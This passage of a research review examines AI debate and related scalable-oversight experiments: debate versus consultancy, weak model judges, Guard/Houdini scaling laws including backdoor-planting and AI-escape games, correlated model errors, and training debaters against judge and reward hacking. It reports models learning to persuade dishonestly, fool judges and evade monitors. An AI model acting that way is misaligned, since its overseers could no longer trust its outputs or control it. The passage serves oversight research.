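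Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling instead of training the debaters. This means generating N outputs and keeping the one that a scoring model scores highest. At each turn, the debater wrote 16 arguments. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, read each argument next to a placeholder reply from the opponent and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct. In one example, two arguments that a narrator does not regard another character as a hero received probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%, so the debater used the first. The method requires no answer key because it selects arguments for how well they persuade a judge rather than for whether they are true.

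To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection. They gave each an Elo rating, as in chess, which predicts how often one debater will beat another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

With best-of-16, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60. The 201-point difference means GPT-4-Turbo should persuade the judge about 76% of the time when each model argues both sides equally often.

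More persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often. When two copies of the same model debated, both sides improved, but the side with the correct answer improved more. By contrast, as selection made consultants more persuasive, those arguing for wrong answers gained more, and judges' accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

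Whether judges know when they are likely to be right also matters for oversight. Discarding human judgments made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining judgments were correct. Combining up to six people's judgments on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. When people misjudged a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of these cases.

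### Why the later experiments succeeded

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing the first two with the last two cannot isolate a cause.

| | One turn | Two turns | Human debaters | Model debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it for 90 seconds | All of it for 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Length of the exchange | One argument each | Argument and counter-argument | 2.7 rounds on average | 3 rounds |
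| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes | In one version |
| Debate compared with | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | Consultancy | Consultancy |
| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy in the comparison | 72–74% | 75% | 74% | 78% |

Some explanations can be tested within a single experiment. Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge, and human accuracy was the same, so the questions are apparently not necessary. More time did not help in the one-turn experiment either. Accuracy in its pilots was practically the same with 60 seconds as with 120, and most judges in the main experiment answered before their 90 seconds were up.

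The evidence on how many rounds a debate needs is mixed. When GPT-4-Turbo models debated, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. Nobody ran the same test with human judges, who may need more rounds. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the human debates that the judge got wrong had ended after a single round.

In Khan and colleagues' first pilot, debate already beat consultancy, even though the debaters were the same version of GPT-4 that Michael and colleagues had used, with a 32,000-token context window and no selection among arguments. This weakens the popular explanation that the two studies' results differed because Khan's debaters were more skilled. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had made the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results", and human judges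 were less accurate when weaker models debated. But the results may also differ because of the prompts, or because Michael and colleagues' sample was too small. With 87 GPT-4 debates, the margin of error on the 78% is about nine points in either direction.

Verified quotations can't explain the difference, because all four experiments used them in some form, but they do seem to account for much of the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues tested debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could present only quotations, only arguments, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. This matches the one-turn experiment, in which quotations helped people and arguments, if anything, slightly hurt them.

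The positive and negative results may therefore not conflict. Parrish and colleagues tested how much arguments help judges who already have the quotations and some time with the story. The later researchers tested how much two opposing debaters help judges who have neither, or who have only what one expert chose to show them. None of the later researchers gave human judges the debaters' quotations without the arguments, so they have not shown that people would do worse with quotations alone. Two opponents who could only show quotations would still be debating, like the players in the MNIST experiment, who competed only by revealing pixels.

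Some indirect evidence suggests that the arguments matter too. Michael and colleagues' debaters convinced judges with fewer quotations than consultants used, perhaps because judges believe a claim without proof when the opponent does not challenge it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) introduced double consultancy, a variant of consultancy that helps isolate the effect of replies. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither side has seen the other's case. If debate does better than double consultancy, the difference comes from the debaters' replies to each other and not from hearing both sides.

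### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time simplifies the comparison because guessing scores 50% in both debate and consultancy. But few people would consult an expert who was wrong that often, so the rule may make debate look better than it is.

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges with a human consultant were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with an honest one. Suppose instead that consultants chose their own answers and were right 90% of the time. If judges treated them as before, accuracy would be 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, slightly better than debate. Consultancy would match debate if consultants were right about 86% of the time. These are only rough estimates,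 because judges would probably trust such consultants more, and the questions that an expert gets wrong may be harder than average.

The rule also partly explains why accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. If a consultant were so persuasive that judges always agreed, accuracy would be 50%, because half of the assigned answers are wrong. Even a selection method that helped honest and dishonest consultants equally would eventually bring accuracy down to that level. The rule does not explain why dishonest consultants gained more from selection, so that finding is better evidence of a danger in training a single adviser to please its judge.

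Safety also depends on whether the judge catches the consultant's errors. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 90% of the time but catches none of the errors. A system trained on such approval could learn to make exactly the errors that the judge misses. The low accuracy with dishonest consultants measures this risk, which a high average would hide. The weakness also appears without hidden texts. When Carro and colleagues had a single expert argue to people about scientific developments, the people's accuracy went from 51% to 49%, which was not a significant change.

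Later researchers have therefore also used open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports results for both kinds of consultancy, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the open kind as its main comparison.

### Assigned sides and missing text

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers. In all four story experiments, the researchers assigned them, as Irving and colleagues had done with MNIST, so one debater always had to argue for a false answer.

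The story experiments test whether honesty is the best strategy less stringently than the MNIST experiments. On MNIST, the honest player had to beat every possible lie, but on a story question the honest debater faced only one, chosen by the experimenters from the dataset's options. A debater who could invent an answer might find a better lie. The honest side also lost 12% to 16% of the debates. Honesty was clearly the better strategy on average, but a debater able to predict which lies would succeed could tell only those and otherwise be truthful. Only experiments in which debaters learn from winning and losing can show whether they would learn to do this.

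Assigning positions to debaters may also make debate look better than it is, because language models are worse at defending what they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions without a correct answer, models persuaded judges more often when their assigned position matched their prior belief. Khan and colleagues found that models arguing for a wrong answer would often concede, which raises the judge's accuracy for a reason unrelated to debate. They chose QuALITY partly because a long story usually contains quotations that seem to support the most plausible wrong answer, which made concessions rarer. For the same reason, they advise optimizing debaters for persuasiveness rather than for the judge's accuracy. A model that chose a wrong answer itself would probably believe it, and so defend it better than a model assigned to argue for an answer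 it doesn't believe.

The judge also benefits from having exactly two answers, one of which must be correct, because refuting one proves the other. Real questions rarely come with this guarantee, and in the 2018 game both debaters could be wrong.

Judges in the story debates also considered the entire exchange and picked the more likely answer, whereas in the original game a single refuted claim could decide the debate. Michael and colleagues deliberately did not tell judges to vote against anyone caught lying, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. These experiments therefore don't test whether judging one small disputed claim is enough.

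Other assumptions from 2018 held up better. People judged the debates, and the debaters needed no answer key to prepare their arguments. However, Michael and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each debate so that they could learn from mistakes, which overseers of a more capable system could not do. Khan and colleagues gave judges no such feedback after the initial training, and selected them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

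The judge's handicap is the largest departure from the original proposal, because a single quotation can make up for it. The experiments therefore test the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie when the refutation is short and anyone can understand it. Even then, the claim depends on checking that quotations are genuine. Khan and colleagues note that without this check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

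Experts know much that they cannot support by quoting a passage. A model may likewise have learned something from millions of examples, none of which proves it alone, and Michael and colleagues doubt that debaters could always justify such knowledge briefly. They did not find obfuscated arguments a significant problem in their debates, but their questions gave little opportunity for them, because a debater can usually check a false claim about a story against a passage. This was not possible with Barnes's argument about the water pipes.

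## Judges who see the same material but reason less well

In the story debates, the judge lacked the text that the debaters could read. Researchers next studied debates with a capability gap, in which the judge sees the same material as the debaters but reasons less well. In most of these experiments, they also replaced human judges with weaker language models.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made both changes in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They expect superhuman AI to surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so they wanted the gap to come from such abilities and not only from information. They used models as judges because models cost less and work faster than people, and the study took about five million model calls, which would be impossible with human judges. Models also vary in strength, so an experimenter can change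 the size of the gap.

Both changes have drawbacks. A judge who sees everything may already know the answer, so showing that debate beats a coin flip or a one-sided adviser no longer means much, and debate has to beat the same judge answering alone. The gap in reasoning ability is also harder to control, because a model that scores lower on general benchmarks may be just as good at the task in question. Experiments with model judges are of little use for studying human biases.

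### Nine tasks and four judges

In the main experiment, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds. The judge was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro or another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Type of task | Question sets | What the judge lacks |
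|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY's long stories, BoolQ's short articles, graduate-level science questions with an explanatory article | The text, and usually some ability |
| Nothing hidden | Exam questions, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, the same kind of science questions without the article | Ability only |
| Images | College-level questions with pictures | Nothing, because only Gemini 1.5 Pro could see images |

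Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks. But Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy with assigned answers a weak baseline. When debate was compared with the judge answering alone, the results depended on whether a text was hidden from the judge.

With a hidden text, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than without one. All four did better still when they could read the text themselves, so even a weak model got more from the source than from a debate about it. With nothing hidden, the advantage mostly disappeared:

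| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two judges in the middle, because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no gap to overcome. Those two judges produced one small gain and one null result, and the gain is weak evidence because it is one of several comparisons. The same judges did benefit from debate when a text was hidden, so the switch from people to models can't fully explain the weaker results here. Much of debate's value in the story experiments probably came from giving the judge information it lacked.

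The judges' training may also have been a problem. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the models are unfamiliar with weighing two opposing arguments. They suggest training judges to do this.

Several changes that might have helped had little effect. Three rounds of debate were no better than one. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised the debaters' Elo ratings but not the judge's accuracy. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters', which was better. Stronger debaters led judges to the truth more often, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY.

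### When the model chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues also let the model pick the answer it argues for, which is closer to how a developer might use these methods. They compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chose and its opponent must defend the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% with nothing hidden and 71% with images.

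Judges usually agreed with an open consultant, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On hidden-text tasks, open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

Equal accuracy can hide a difference that matters for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly:

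| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 80 of 84 | 75 of 84 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Correct verdicts | 83 | 83 |

If these verdicts became rewards, consultancy would reward 13 wrong answers and debate only eight.

However, the experiment did not let debaters choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues reused the debates with assigned sides and, in each one, treated the debater assigned the model's preferred answer as the one who had chosen. The opponent could never agree with that answer, although the 2018 game would have allowed it to.

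### Measuring oversight as the gap grows

A method that works across a small gap may fail across a large one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly methods fail as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Every model plays both roles against many others and gets a separate Elo rating for each role.

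They then compare these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expect three phases. A model that is too weak to play gains nothing from small improvements. Beyond some threshold, its game rating rises in a straight line with its general rating. Once it plays perfectly, further ability adds nothing. They first checked this pattern on a counting game with a known winning strategy and then fitted straight lines, with flat ends where the data called for them, to four oversight games:

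| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them | Finds the impostor through discussion and votes | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer | Judges which answer is correct | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
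| Backdoor Code | Plants a hidden flaw in a program | Decides whether the program has one | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | Plays the company's monitor | Guards improve, Houdinis stay nearly level | 9.4% |

The last column refers to a chain of oversight rather than a single game. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one, much as in recursive reward modeling. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success and look for the best number of steps.

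Suppose the final model is 400 general points above the first Guard, each general point adds one point to both game ratings, and the final Houdini's game rating equals the first Guard's. If the first Guard oversees the final model directly, it then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, the Guard leads by 200 points at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time (0.76²). With two models in between, each step succeeds 82% of the time but all three succeed only 56% of the time, so two steps are best.

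This works only because the example favors the Guard, who would beat a Houdini of equal general ability ten times out of eleven. If players of equal ability were evenly matched, oversight across the same gap would succeed 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. Adding trusted models in between can therefore only extend an advantage the overseer already has.

For all four games, the estimated success rate generally falls as the overseen model gets stronger. Debate's rate of 51.7% at 400 points is hardly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. It is still much higher than the rates for the other games, but random play almost never wins those. The more encouraging result for debate is that better judges did better, while stronger debaters gained no advantage over them. However, the test used only 20 questions from each of four sets, and the judges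 hardly improved on one set.

The percentages are also extrapolations. The strongest model in the study was 274 points above the weakest, so no pair had a gap of 400. Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines continue and that each step is independent of the last. They instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to, and they did not use one model's judgments to train the next. Stronger models were better at planting backdoors because they more often produced ones that worked, not because they were better at deception. Their working backdoors escaped detection no more often than those from weaker models.

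### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The mixed results left open what makes debate useful when the judge sees the same material as the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal looked for a way to predict when debate helps. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check every answer.

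One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. Unlike Kenton's debaters, the critic never had to defend a view it did not hold. After two rounds of argument, the judge labeled the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline was open consultancy, in which only the proposer argued.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows how much debate raised this score, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking themselves.

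| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judges who checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
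| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claim instead of merely summarizing it. Neither was true of the other two pairs. The debater in every pair, including the two that gained nothing, was better at verifying answers than at producing them. That is a popular explanation for why critics should help, but it wasn't enough unless the critic also had knowledge the judge lacked.

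Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case of each kind in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. In one, the problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected requests only when s was smaller than n. The critic pointed out that the sum is at least 2n − 1, the value reached when every other node is attached directly to the root. With three nodes the minimum is five, so the program wrongly accepted a request for a sum of three. The judge had approved the program after trying the supplied examples without the critic, but with the critic it worked out the minimum itself, traced the counterexample and rejected the program.

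In the other case, a program failed when its input was zero, and the critic correctly objected. The judge made a table of checks, but the row for zero described a special case that did not exist in the program. The judge then confidently rejected the objection. The debate had supplied the right evidence, and a judge that read the program carefully could have used it.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that gained, a judge that saw only the solution and this message reached the same verdict as after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique may be enough for labeling answers, though later rounds might help in training. The successful method is closer to the critiques of Saunders and McAleese than to the long exchanges of the 2018 proposal.

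Debate also reduced the more harmful kind of error, approving wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, judges did this 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. In a test on code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not match the gain from debate, so more computation alone does not explain that gain.

These results can also be read less favorably, because in the successful pairs the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. An experimenter could have obtained labels of about the same quality by using the critic's verdict directly. A judge that checks claims is worth having if it also resists a mistaken or dishonest critic, but testing it with an honest critic that has no stake in either answer gives little evidence of whether it does.

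Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Giving the judge a simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on a small set of labeled examples before relying on debate for a new kind of task. Such examples would be hard to get for research plans and other work that nobody can easily verify.

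### People and models judging the same debates

Since most of these judges were models, it matters whether people respond to debates in the same way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared human and model judges on 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with skeptical ones. In each session, a person judged a claim true or false, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant, and then judged the claim again. They ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions, which took about 11 minutes each.

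| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The overall advantage of debate was statistically significant, but the advantage among skeptics was not (p = 0.2). It is also unclear whether debate's advantage was larger for people with mainstream views, since the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. They differed mainly in how they responded to consultants. When a consultant argued against a correct belief, 60% of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39% of skeptics.

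GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time as a judge of debates, almost exactly as often as people. But it gave the same verdict as the human judge only 68% of the time. If these figures describe the same debates, the person and the model were both wrong in about 14% of cases, and each was wrong alone in about 16%, so the model did not make about half of the people's mistakes. A debater that learned to fool GPT-4o would not necessarily have learned to fool people.

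Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and beliefs of their participants. This raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5% but did not make it agree with people more often about debates, so it was not a very successful simulation of biased human judges. GPT-4o was also the debater in every condition, so when it judged there was no capability gap between judge and debaters, although the debaters could draw on reference sources.

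The larger study by Carro and colleagues, on little-known scientific developments, collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but its main result comes from only 92 people. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a significant change after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). With so few people, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. People who began with a false belief about the topic improved from 20% to 44%, and those who began with a true one from 62% to 70%, but neither change is significant on its own.

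Model judges read debates on the same questions, with varied results:

| Judge, with no instructions about what to believe | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant gain) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant loss) |

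People gained more from debate than any of these models did, but nearly all the models still ended up far more accurate than people. The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could correct fewer of their answers and mislead them on more. The results therefore show only that these people had more to learn from the debates, not that people are better judges.

Carro and colleagues gave the models a true or a false belief to start from. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if they met strong reasons to, so a model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction. They also wrote the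 statements themselves and had no experts check them.

The size of the gap in ability between judge and debater may explain part of the pattern. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to benefit, and that the small open models were too weak to evaluate its arguments, much like the strongest and weakest judges in Kenton's study. The human result fits this explanation less well, since people presumably knew least about these topics and still benefited. Ability at the particular task and willingness to check a claim may matter more than general ability, as in Elasky's experiments.

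### Whether a weaker model can stand in for a person

A weaker model resembles a human overseer in that it makes more mistakes than the debaters. But it may make the same kinds of mistakes as they do, because language models learn from much of the same text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It rated only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B as correct, although Llama had scored ten points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the test.

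More capable models also made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and that models from the same developer or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. This complicates the debate experiments, because judge and debater came from the same developer in all five of Elasky's pairs, and three of Kenton's four judges came from the same developer as the debaters they judged.

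Using a judge from another developer may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the answer is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. The measured rate of shared errors was also only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method it was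 slightly higher. Replacing an inaccurate judge with a more accurate one may therefore help more than replacing it with a less similar one.

Gorbett and colleagues had the models judge claims separately. A debate could expose errors that separate judgments miss, but only if a debater objects. Most of the errors Elasky's critics made were approving bad solutions, not inventing faults in good ones. If the proposer, critic and judge share a blind spot, the debate contains no objection for the judge to check. Experiments that assign one debater to the correct answer can't detect this problem, because they guarantee that one debater will argue for it.

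The reply is that a weaker model can be tested as a supervisor in its own right, rather than as a stand-in for a person. Developers already use models to grade other models' answers and to supply rewards in training, and an earlier model may well supervise a later one. For that purpose, Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6 is a realistic test. The relevant question is then how well the two models do together, and human weaknesses matter less.

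This reply is reasonable for the later steps of the chain that Engels and colleagues describe, but people are still needed at the first step to establish that the earlier model is trustworthy enough to judge. If that model shares an error with its successor, each further step may pass the error on without any disagreement to alert people. Carro and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that debate's benefits for people carry over to fully automated supervision. Assuming the reverse is equally unsafe, because a debate that works for a careful model judge may not work for a tired person with a strong opinion.

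## Training models to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. In most debate experiments with language models, however, researchers prompted already trained models to argue or, like Khan and colleagues, had a scoring model pick the most persuasive of several arguments. These experiments show how well a judge does with the models available at the time, but they can't show what a model learns when it is rewarded for winning.

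A judge's mistakes also do more damage in training than in a single test, because a model rewarded for fooling the judge may end up doing little else. Theorists had warned about this problem, known as judge hacking. NYU's Alignment Research Group wanted to train debaters partly to find out whether debate "can withstand optimization pressure".

Training also changes how researchers measure success. With prompted models, they measured how often the judge was right. A trained model answers users without an opponent or judge, so the main question is whether training has made its own answers more accurate.

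### Debaters with assigned sides

Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters in a 2023 update from Anthropic. The debaters were copies of Claude 2 that could read a QuALITY story, and the judge was a version of Claude 2 that could not. In the company's previous attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and become incoherent over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single statement for an assigned answer, without seeing the other statement.

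The judge gave each answer a score, and a debater's reward was the score of its own answer minus the score of the other. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, for example, one debater would gain 1.5 and the other would lose 1.5. The debaters learned from these rewards, and later versions usually beat earlier ones. The judge learned from the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained on the same questions without debates stayed at about 67%.

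These averages cover debaters of every strength, so the improvement came from training the judge, which required an answer key. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. To test whether such a judge could work without an answer key, Anthropic planned to train it on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new kind of task with the frozen model as judge.

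NYU's Alignment Research Group also began with single statements, using openly available models. Before fine-tuning, these models argued like high-school debaters, opening with phrases such as "Good morning, judge" and often running out of space before reaching their main argument. After fine-tuning, more skillful debaters led to more accurate judgments. But the same happened with models trained as consultants, which argue without an opponent, so the group could not attribute the improvement to debate.

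Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael continued this work with two-round debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, a small model, and their judge was the far more capable GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the story.

Arnesen and colleagues first had to train the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, because it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they argued for the correct answer only half the time. They fine-tuned it on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies until its stated confidence matched how often it was right. They didn't train it on the debaters' own transcripts, and they never rewarded the debaters for making the judge more accurate.

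The debaters learned by direct preference optimization, a method that takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate went on separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. The usual method records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, turning the scores r₀ and r₁ into a probability that the model should prefer the first speech:

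P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁)))

Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a probability of 80%, and scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give 98.5%. A slightly better speech therefore changes the model less than a much better one.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones. Training consultants brought no such improvement.

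To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three kinds of consultancy. The strongest was double consultancy, in which neither consultant sees the other's case. The researchers also sorted the questions by whether the debater picked the correct answer when it could choose, before its self-play training.

| What the judge reads | All questions | Debater picked the right answer | Debater picked the wrong answer |
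|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the benefit came from hearing a case for both answers. Debate beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points on the easier questions, but by 3.7 points on those the debater had gotten wrong. A debater free to choose would have defended the wrong answer on these questions, but assigning sides guaranteed that someone argued for the right one.

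Replies to the opponent do not seem to explain debate's advantage, since judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply. This fits poorly with the 2018 argument, which depends on refuting lies. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the opponent mattered during training instead, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before training, while the trained consultants apparently quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' skill also carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, probably because the consultants had learned what pleased one particular judge.

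### Choosing the best arguments instead of training

Debaters with assigned sides can become more persuasive, but they can't learn to give better answers, because they don't choose which answer to defend. Later researchers therefore had one model, the solver, write its own solution to a problem and another, the critic, comment on it.

Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this arrangement without training, using best-of-N selection as a cheaper substitute. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker model judged the results. Each problem took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500, so most of the findings come from only 28 problems.

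The selection works backward from the end of the debate. Suppose the judge initially gives solution A a 90% chance of being correct and solution B a 70% chance. After the most damaging critique of each, the estimates fall to 30% for A and 60% for B. A solver that considers only the judge's initial estimates would choose A, while one that also accounts for the critiques would choose B.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect and countered the same effect on formal proofs. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. A rebuttal round further improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

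Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones. If this holds in real training, developers could skip training the opponent, which is a central part of debate. But Gould and colleagues warn that their method may be too noisy to detect a small benefit, and that a better critic may be needed only once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one. Best-of-N also selects only from what the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can discover a trick on one problem, use it on thousands of others and make it far more common.

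### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that an AI judge supplies the reward. Zachary Kenton, who had led the 2024 comparison of judges on nine tasks, worked with Janzer and other colleagues to test whether a critic could make this training safer. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems like those in AIME, a competition for American high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen, meaning it was not trained during the experiment.

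The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. It played both solver and critic:

1. The solver reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
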